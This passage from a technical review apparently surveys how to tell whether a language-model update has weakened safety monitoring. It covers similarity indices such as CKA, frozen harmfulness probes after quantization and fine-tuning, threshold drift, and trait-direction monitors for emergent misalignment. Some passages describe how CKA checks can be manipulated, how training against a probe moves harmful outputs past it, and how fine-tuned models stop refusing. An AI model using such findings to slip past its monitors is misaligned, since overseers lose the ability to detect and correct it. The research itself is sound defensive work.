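CKA was the least sensitive, as the variance example suggests. PWCCA was too sensitive to differences between seeds. By its measure, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in another than from any other layer in its own network, even layers at very different depths.

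Ding and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a developer's situation, using 100 copies of one BERT checkpoint fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies did similarly well on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy on a set of unusual questions ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The researchers measured each copy's distance from the most accurate one, using activations on ordinary questions only, and compared it with the gap in accuracy on the unusual ones. The rank correlation between the distance and the gap was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. A value of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

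Internal measurements on ordinary inputs can therefore give some information about behaviour on untested inputs. A correlation of about 0.5 could help a developer choose which of 100 updates to examine first, but it is too weak to rule out a problem in any single update. The correlation may also depend on which behaviour is tested. When both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied, the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24 for questions about antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 for questions about numbers.

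Later experiments showed that CKA can change a lot when a network's function hardly does. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 images and shifted a group of them together without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell almost to 0, although the same linear classifier could still classify both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activation far enough also made CKA drop sharply.

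A single point can distort CKA, which is another reason to leave out a language model's first token, as Roger and colleagues did. If that token's activation is unusually large and similar in both models, it can hold CKA near 1 even when the rest of the activations have changed. A change in that activation alone can also lower CKA.

Davari and colleagues then trained a network to change the CKA between its layers while preserving its outputs. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of CKA scores form a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5%. Someone who controls the training could presumably manipulate a CKA check in the same way. This is a bigger concern for an outside auditor than for a developer checking its own routine updates.

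Csiszárik and colleagues inserted an extra linear layer into a trained network and adjusted it to lower CKA while preserving the outputs. CKA with the original activations fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. That is lower than the average of 0.92 between separately trained networks of the same general type, measured after the researchers had fitted a linear layer to connect them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push CKA towards 0 between networks that compute the same function, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar fall from adding irrelevant noise.

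The opposite error, in which CKA misses a real difference, is more dangerous for a safety check because a developer could conclude that little had changed. Csiszárik and colleagues cite research on continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks. In that research, CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 indices, 14 network architectures and six tests. Two tests check whether an index tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between models that differ only in their training seed. The other four check whether it can distinguish models with known differences in training, or layers at different depths. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models, and no index did best everywhere.

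CKA may be unreliable even for language models, where it ranked first. In the benchmark's detailed example, which uses BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with differences in the models' predicted probabilities, but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Nearest-neighbour overlap did slightly better on both, at 0.54 and 0.17. Another test added artificial clues to the training data that gave away the answer, then measured how well each index separated models by how dependable those clues had been. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 for image models but only 0.38 for BERT, compared with 0.64 for nearest-neighbour overlap. This test resembles a problem developers face, since an update may teach a model to get the same answers in a worse way.

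*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compares CKA with other measures in networks with one layer reset or randomised. CKA could distinguish the two kinds of damage, but it predicted test accuracy less well than activation disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence did.

None of these indices can be expected to correlate perfectly with differences in model output. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that if two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models can also reach the same output through different activations. And when the activations differ, an index may ignore the differences that affect the output.

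### Inflated scores from small samples

CKA tends to be too high when there are few prompts and many entries per activation. This is partly because the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ hold each prompt's similarity to itself. These numbers are always positive and usually large, so the two matrices share a pattern even when the models have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA approaches 1 even for pairs of random matrices as the number of entries outgrows the number of samples.

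If activations are independent random numbers, CKA between two unrelated sets is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of prompts and d is the number of entries in each activation vector. With 4,096 entries, that is 0.97 for 115 prompts and still 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have entries, so the inflation is normally smaller, but a CKA of 0.97 on 115 prompts isn't enough by itself to show that two sets of activations are similar.

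Using more prompts makes CKA scores more stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, although one with a narrow Gaussian kernel needed 30,000. Another way to reduce small-sample bias is to use an estimator that sets the diagonals of the similarity matrices to zero. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses one that processes the data in small batches, so a large network's activations needn't all fit in memory at once. Corrected scores can be slightly negative when two sets of activations are unrelated.

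Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any index. They shuffle the rows of one model's activations, so that each prompt is paired with the wrong one, and recompute the score. In their simulations they did this 200 times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed becomes the new zero point τ, and the calibrated score is

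(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the observed score is below τ.

If the observed CKA is 0.98 and τ is 0.975, the calibrated score is 0.2. Nearest-neighbour overlap needs much less correction because its expected value for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), regardless of the models' width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Earlier work had suggested that image and language models become more alike as they become more capable, a well-known finding for which the correction weakened the CKA evidence. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation between the language models' capability and their CKA with the image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Some of the apparent trend in CKA had come from larger models being wider,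 and some from reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score highly by luck.

Shuffling the prompts tests whether two models are more similar than unrelated ones would be. An updated model will nearly always pass that test, even after harmful fine-tuning, because it inherits most of its structure from the reference checkpoint. The useful comparison is again with matched benign controls. The warning about picking the best layer also applies to picking the worst. The lowest CKA across 32 layers will look worse than a typical layer's even if nothing unusual has happened, so a developer who reports the lowest value should compare it with the lowest value from each control.

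Xiong and colleagues recommend a different quantity, the centered kernel distance (CKD), for work with limited samples. It uses the same centered matrices of pairwise similarities as CKA, but it subtracts one from the other instead of taking the cosine of the angle between them. If S(X, Y) is the average product of matching entries in the two matrices, after dividing each matrix by its number of units, then

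CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y).

Xiong and colleagues show that CKD² has an unbiased estimator, one that is right on average at any sample size above a small minimum. They prove that no such estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They also show that the error shrinks as the numbers of prompts and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. The error is also smaller when the two models are close together, which suits updates, where most distances should be small. The full correction allows for recordings of only some of a network's units, as with electrodes in a brain. A developer can read every unit, so a simpler correction for the sample of prompts is enough.

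CKD also changes when an update rescales all the activations, while CKA does not. But rotations still don't affect it, and it weights features the same way as CKA. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, CKD² is only 0.02% of S(X, X), even though the update completely replaced the smaller feature.

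## Frozen probes and what an update does to them

Similarity indices compare all of a layer's activations at once. A probe, usually a linear classifier, reads one chosen property from them, such as whether a request is harmful.

### Training a probe and reading its score

The developer collects prompts with known labels, runs them through the reference checkpoint and records the activation at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several. Each entry is then standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe's score for a standardised activation x is

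s = w · x + b,

where w holds one weight per entry and b is an offset. Logistic regression, the usual training method, chooses w and b to minimise

Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ‖w‖²,

with yᵢ = 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is large when a score has the wrong sign, and the second keeps the weights small. A score of 0 corresponds to an estimated 50% probability that the prompt is harmful, and a score of 2 to about 88%. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along w, so movement at right angles to w has no effect on it.

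A high probe score means that a prompt resembles the ones the developer labelled harmful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on a test set in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt held out of training, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. But on prompts from another source, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The score also doesn't show what the model will do with the request.

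Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that their findings informed the probes Google runs on public versions of Gemini. They chose each probe's threshold on a validation set, giving the most weight to false positives. A probe's weights and threshold both depend on the activations of one version of the model.

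### Two tests after an update

A developer can apply the old w and b to the updated model's activations. This frozen probe tests whether the property can still be read in the same place. The developer can also train a new probe on the updated model's activations, using the same labelled prompts. This retrained probe tests whether the information is still there in a form that a linear classifier can read.

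Suppose an activation has only two entries. Harmless prompts form a round cloud centred on (−1, 0), harmful prompts form one centred on (1, 0), and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe uses only the first entry. The centres are d = 2 standard deviations apart, and for clouds of this shape the probe's AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An update then rotates every activation by an angle θ. Along the frozen probe's direction, the centres are now only d cos θ apart, but a retrained probe can rotate by the same angle and keep the full separation d.

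| Rotation | AUROC of the frozen probe | AUROC of a retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 180° | 0.08 | 0.92 |

At 90° the harmful prompts lie directly above the harmless ones, and the frozen probe does no better than chance even though the distance between the two groups hasn't changed. At 180° the probe ranks most harmful prompts below harmless ones, much as in the earlier example where an update swapped one entry's values. CKA would be 1 in every row.

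Real rotations can do less damage than this. Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors of each, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model and one tuned to follow instructions. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation a retrained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% the cosine formula predicts. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to w.

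### Forgetting that a retrained probe does not find

Research on continual learning made the same distinction before language-model monitors were common. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that shuffling the features that feed a network's output layer would ruin the network's accuracy without destroying any information. The output layer is itself a linear classifier, so testing a network on an old task with its old output layer is much like using a frozen probe.

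After an image classifier trained on one set of classes was trained on another, its accuracy on the first set fell from 85% to about 63%. This drop is the observed forgetting. A probe retrained on the last block of layers lost only 5.7 points, from 85.8% to 80.1%. In the block before it, a retrained probe lost 1.1 points, although an earlier study of the same setup had measured a CKA of just 0.31 there. In a longer experiment with ten tasks, accuracy on the first task fell from about 82% to 21%, while a retrained probe still reached 65%. A network four times as wide had no better observed accuracy, but its retrained probe reached 70.5%, a benefit of the extra width that the outputs alone didn't show.

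The observed forgetting is still real, since a user of that network would have received wrong answers. The retrained probe shows only that the network should be fairly easy to repair.

### Duan's test of 2,520 cases

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran the largest test of frozen safety probes after routine updates. It used two openly released chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four monitors:

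- harmfulness, trained on prompts that a public dataset labels harmful or harmless;
- privacy, which detects personal details such as names and addresses in a text;
- refusal-compliance, which separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them;
- high-stakes, which separates matched high-stakes and low-stakes prompts written from templates.

Duan trained probes at six layers, reading the last token of the prompt, and repeated each with five random subsets of the training data. The twelve kinds of update included five forms of quantization, three LoRA adapters (trained for general instructions, safe refusals and removing personal details), and the same three adapters merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model. The full design has 2,880 combinations, but three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which leaves 2,520.

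| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
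| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning does not depend on Duan's exact cutoff for a large drop. With cutoffs anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantization cases counted as large drops, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Numerical noise can't explain the gap. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, a 2026 study of 1,392 probe transfers, changing the batch size or numerical precision never moved a prompt probe's accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points. Duan suggests that quantization methods are designed to preserve what a model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The evidence that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is weaker, because QLoRA was tested only with the safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters.

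Privacy probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, followed by harmfulness at 36%, high-stakes at 21% and refusal-compliance at 8%. Some of this spread comes from the AUROC scale. The typical refusal-compliance probe started at 0.993 and the typical privacy probe at 0.848. If scores are roughly normal, a fall of 0.05 removes about 36% of the separation d for that refusal-compliance probe but only 19% for the privacy probe. Privacy still does worse when measured by d, with a median loss of about 31%, compared with 8% for refusal-compliance. Duan also notes that two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly retrained how the model handles personal details.

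The probes Duan retrained in 42 cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information had mostly survived, but the frozen probes were reading from the wrong place. This fits with *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which reports that new probes trained on post-trained versions of the OLMo-3 models made fewer errors distinguishing true from false than probes on the base model.

### Predicting which probes will fail

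Retesting every probe at every layer takes labelled data and time, so Duan tried to predict the drops before testing the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and some geometric measures, such as the distance between the two classes. Since the type of update already explains much of the variation in the drops, Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables of average drops.

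For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. For an unseen model, the predictor barely outperformed the table, at 0.67 to 0.64, but the data covered only two models, which gave it little to learn from. A developer could use the predicted ranking to decide which probes to check first, but a low predicted drop isn't a good enough reason to skip a check.

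### Repairing a probe without labels

Retraining needs labelled prompts, but Duan found a cheaper repair. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, which gives pairs of activations hᵢ and hᵢ′, and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations back into the old ones:

A hᵢ′ ≈ hᵢ for every prompt i.

The frozen probe then takes A h′ as input instead of h′. In the two-dimensional example, A would rotate the activations back by θ. The same map works for every probe at a given layer of a given updated model. Duan doesn't specify the fitting method, but two standard choices are ridge regression, which minimises Σ‖A hᵢ′ − hᵢ‖² plus a penalty on large entries in A, and the Procrustes fit described earlier.

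Duan tested the repair on 216 cases. It was needed in 111 and succeeded in all of them. The criterion for success was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, but the results were much better than required. Privacy probes had an AUROC of 0.855 before the update and lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best maps brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861.

Two controls made the probes much worse. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, which rules out that any rotation would have helped. The other fitted the map on shuffled pairs, matching each new activation with the old activation for a different prompt. Its failure shows that the map has to capture how each prompt's activation moved, not just match the overall shape of the two sets. The map was also tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it, so memorisation couldn't have explained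 its success.

The repair helps monitor prompts, but it removes the evidence of drift. A perfect map would give every prompt the score it had in the old model, even if the updated model responded to the prompt quite differently.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of example prompts, and train the probe on those angles instead of fitting a map. Rotating all the activations together leaves the angles unchanged. These probes lost less accuracy after updates than standard probes did. The standard probes lost much more accuracy after fine-tuning on refusals than after quantization alone, which independently supports Duan's main result.

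### How far the result generalises

Duan's 2,520 cases come from only 21 updated models, six of which are merged copies of others. Both original models are small. The high-stakes monitor is synthetic, although leaving it out made the gap between quantization and fine-tuning slightly larger. The refusal-compliance monitor's labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refused them, so its stability is not evidence that refusals were stable.

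The bigger problem is that other researchers found much smaller drops after larger updates. Tsatsos's models had been fully instruction-tuned or trained on 800,000 examples from a reasoning model, and the probes' performance hardly changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested harmfulness probes on 16 updates between public checkpoints, including Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. In their own LoRA runs, the median change was about −0.009, compared with Duan's −0.037, and they couldn't explain the difference.

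One possible reason is that the probes read different token positions. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, while Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt. When Shire and Kim used the last position instead, one probe lost 0.048, although they had also reselected its layer. The model that the update starts from may matter too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for whether the model represents a prompt as a test, each trained at a different stage of OLMo's training. The probe directions from the three post-trained stages were within about 4° of one another, but 34° to 44° from the base model's.

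### A good AUROC with a broken threshold

After an update, a probe can rank prompts as well as before and still fail in use. AUROC won't reveal this failure because it measures only the ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

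Shire and Kim found a real case of almost exactly this size. They set a threshold on Mistral-7B's base model and kept it for the instruction-tuned version. The false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. An update can also make the probe miss more harmful prompts, which is more dangerous. Between Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and v0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one, yet none met Duan's criteria for a failed probe. CKA was no better at detecting these changes. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, it never fell below 0.993 at any layer, but the false positive rate roughly tripled.

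To check a frozen probe's threshold after an update, a developer reruns about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model, counts how many the probe flags, and moves the threshold if necessary. In nine comparisons, this brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target without any new labels. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral base model's update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. The check is still needed when a realignment map is used, because maps fitted by ridge regression left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests, and Procrustes maps did so in 13.

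All of this evidence about changes between model versions comes from open-weight releases. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini mainly on changes in the inputs, such as much longer prompts and multi-turn conversations.

### What a falling score shows

If only the average score falls, the threshold may be wrong while the ranking is still good. If the frozen probe's AUROC falls but a retrained probe does well, the layer still encodes the property, but in a different way. If both probes do poorly, the property has become harder to read at that layer, though it may still be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In all three cases, the old monitor needs to be rechecked before anyone relies on it, and any safety argument that depended on it has a premise that is no longer supported.

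A fall in a frozen probe's performance is poor evidence that the model has become more dangerous. Duan's harmfulness probes degraded mainly after training intended to make the models safer. Shire and Kim found that LoRA training on safety data disturbed the threshold much more than training on general instructions. Training a model against a probe can also cause the fall directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that, in models trained to lower a probe's score, harmful completions drifted past a frozen probe's boundary but remained separable from harmless ones.

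A steady probe score does not show that behaviour is unchanged. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama apparently still recognised harmful requests but had stopped refusing them, and a harmfulness probe could still score well on such a model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgement. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes on the text transferred between versions with little loss, but post-training worsened the models' answers on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, and post-training improved several models' answers.

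## Tracking a model along trait directions

A developer can measure how far an update has moved a model's activations along trait directions, such as the one that separates honest from dishonest behaviour. These directions describe the model, whereas a harmfulness probe scores prompts and so can keep working on a model that has stopped refusing harmful ones.

### Difference of means

The standard way to find a trait direction involves no training. The developer writes some system prompts (instructions that precede the user's question) asking the model to show the trait and others asking for the opposite. The reference checkpoint then processes the same questions after each prompt. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the average activations at one layer under the two kinds of prompt, the trait direction is

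d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

Nghiem and colleagues wrote five prompts encouraging each trait and five discouraging it, and combined each prompt with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side. One prompt against harmlessness is an instruction to help with any request and ignore safety and ethics. Because both sides use the same questions, the content of the questions mostly cancels out, and the difference between the sides reflects the instructions. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the model never had to write a reply.

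To measure an update, the developer runs neutral reference prompts through both versions, without any trait instructions, and computes

Δs = (μ′ − μ) · d,

where μ and μ′ are the average activations before and after the update. Suppose activations have two entries, with h̄⁺ = (2, 5) and h̄⁻ = (5, 1). The difference is (−3, 4), its length is 5, and d is (−0.6, 0.8). If an update shifts the average activation by (1, −2), then Δs is −2.2, so the model has moved away from the trait. A shift of (4, 3) is more than twice as long, but its Δs is 0 because it lies at right angles to d.

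Δs is therefore the part of the mean shift that lies along d. It can detect the addition of the same vector to every activation, which does not affect CKA. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can do almost exactly this, pushing activations along a trait direction the model already has. But Δs shares the main weakness of the mean shift, which is that movements in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out.

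A direction that separates two sets of instructions may have little effect on what the model does. Researchers test this by adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model generates text, which is called steering, and checking whether the trait becomes stronger. Nghiem and colleagues used steering to choose a layer for each model, looking for one where the effect was strong and the text stayed coherent.

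### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, trait directions derived from the model's own replies. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The model answers 20 questions under five phrasings of an instruction to be, say, evil, and again under instructions to be the opposite. A second model scores each reply for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only replies that pass on both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same basic method for 53 traits, including how curious, adaptable and ethical a model is.

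Filtering keeps only replies that show the trait, so there is nothing to average if the model produces none. For this reason, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not build some vectors very early in training. A reference checkpoint with strong safety training might cause the same problem by refusing to play an evil character. Nghiem and colleagues read activations from the prompt instead, which avoids the problem but doesn't confirm that the model would have followed the instruction.

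According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Nghiem and colleagues tested whether such a vector could serve as an alarm for misalignment. For each model, they rebuilt the evil vector from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful replies, then used movement along it to predict how often a fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers. The vector ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.939, but the alarm flagged 25.5% of safe checkpoints and missed 3.7% of dangerous ones. A different way of fitting the predictions cut false alarms to 8.4% but raised misses to 14.7%.

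### A monitor with seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues' own monitor uses seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on seven datasets. Four were for calibration:

- insecure code;
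- bad medical advice;
- a mostly harmless mixture that includes some answers to harmful requests;
- school mathematics.

The other three were for testing: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. Each run used 1,000 examples, and the researchers took a reading every 10 training steps. With three random seeds, this gave 624 calibration checkpoints and 468 test checkpoints.

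At each checkpoint, the model also answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. If all 72 answers are usable, five misaligned ones put a checkpoint over the 6% danger line, so a single answer can change the label of a borderline checkpoint.

For each model, the researchers fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven values of Δs, divided by the typical length of the model's activations. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. The researchers built rival monitors from other inputs in the same way. For each input, the table shows the results from the fitting method that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

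| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the LoRA update, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of drift in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Position on the main axis of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
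| Size of the mean shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Total size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The meaning of the directions matters. When the researchers replaced the seven traits with unrelated ones such as formality, humour and creativity, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. The test of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of learned features, was weaker because each one had only 256 features and was trained for a few seconds.

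Monitoring only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same four misses and five false alarms as monitoring all seven traits, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. But a poor choice of traits can miss far more. Judged by the worst result for any model, harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness looked like the safest three traits on the calibration data, but on the test data a monitor using them missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. Keeping all seven is a sensible precaution for a developer who can't tell in advance which traits will matter.

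Much of the monitor's advantage comes from the random forest. When ridge regression, a linear method, was used instead, the seven-trait monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.936, about the same as for ridge regression on the evil vector. A linear method cannot learn, for instance, that a fall in harmlessness is dangerous only when honesty has fallen too.

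The results hold with a different grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers from the last checkpoint of each of the 36 test runs and gave every checkpoint the same label, safe or dangerous, as GPT-4o. The monitor's decisions also matched the labels from a separate set of 140 questions, with different grading rules, on 96.4% of checkpoints.

The threshold is less stable than the ranking of checkpoints. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the prompts that define the traits, AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Frozen probes also have less stable thresholds than rankings after an update.

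### When the alarm comes

In four of the 24 dangerous test runs, the alarm came before the behavioural test crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. Llama had a longer average lead on financial advice, at 10 steps, but readings were taken every 10 steps, so that is only one checkpoint and shorter leads can't be detected. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so in practice they were early warnings.

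During training, an alarm that comes at the same time as the behaviour can still be early enough, because the developer can go back to a saved checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used behavioural tests every five steps to find the last safe checkpoint in runs on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. These tests needed no access to activations, so the main reason to use an internal monitor instead would be that it takes less compute.

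Once the model has processed the reference prompts, each reading takes only seven dot products and one prediction. The behavioural test has to generate 72 answers and send each one to GPT-4o twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. But for each model, calibration used 12 runs with 13 checkpoints each, or about 11,000 graded answers. A developer would therefore have to monitor more than 12 further runs of the same length before saving any grading, not counting the compute needed to train the calibration runs.

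### Dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions

The matched benign control on extreme sports, described earlier, also tests whether the monitor responds to harmful content. Llama drifted a long way even when trained on the harmless answers, but that drift had a different profile across the seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor therefore predicted a misalignment rate of only 3.4% after that training, compared with 16.3% after training on the dangerous answers.

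Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The six it missed had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, just above the cutoff for dangerous. Four of the six came from Qwen, where the monitor caught only half of the eight dangerous checkpoints. Dangerous training also affected Qwen least, which suggests the monitor may be less reliable in mild cases.

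This is the best evidence that the readings reflect more than ordinary fine-tuning, although the control may have made the task easier. GPT-4o wrote the control's harmless answers as safety-conscious stories, and training on those could push a model towards harmlessness. A routine update on customer-service replies, for example, would probably not have that effect.

### Where a calibrated monitor fails

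The 1.8% figure is for new datasets with the same four models and training method. Nghiem and colleagues also tried the monitor in other settings, first with the original calibration and then with some adjustment.

| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed, original calibration | Missed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of the same models | 21.7% | 8.9% |
| Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model | 0% | 0% |
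| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 16.4% |
| Runs that start from a misaligned model | 100% | no good setting found |

Under full fine-tuning, drift reached its full size within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its predictions were too low. The 8.9% figure comes from a threshold the researchers chose using the test labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

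The monitor, originally calibrated on the four smaller models, transferred well to Phi-4 but failed on Qwen 14B. Phi-4 is just as large, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. Refitting the monitor on Qwen 14B's own fine-tuning runs recovered most of the lost performance, but a developer could not have known beforehand which of the two models would need refitting.

A more basic problem is that Δs measures movement away from the starting point, so a model that is misaligned from the start can remain dangerous while hardly moving. The original monitor never raised an alarm on runs that started misaligned. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint when the researchers set the danger line at 5%, 10% or 15%. With the line at 20%, it missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones. The method therefore depends on a safe reference checkpoint, and it can't establish by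 itself that the checkpoint is safe.

Longer training was easier to handle. In 626-step runs on Alpaca, which stayed harmless, an alarm that used only the distance along the main axis of drift wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers then added the number of training steps to its inputs and a long harmless run to its calibration data. The new alarm flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice. It flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints for three models and 2.8% for Gemma. Adding all seven traits to its inputs made it worse for some models, and one version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

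### What the labelled examples contribute

The definition of a trait direction doesn't specify how far harmlessness must fall before it matters, or whether a rise in confidence makes the fall worse. The monitor learns this from calibration runs with graded answers, so it can distinguish between two updates with equal drift. But it can learn only from the kinds of update in those runs.

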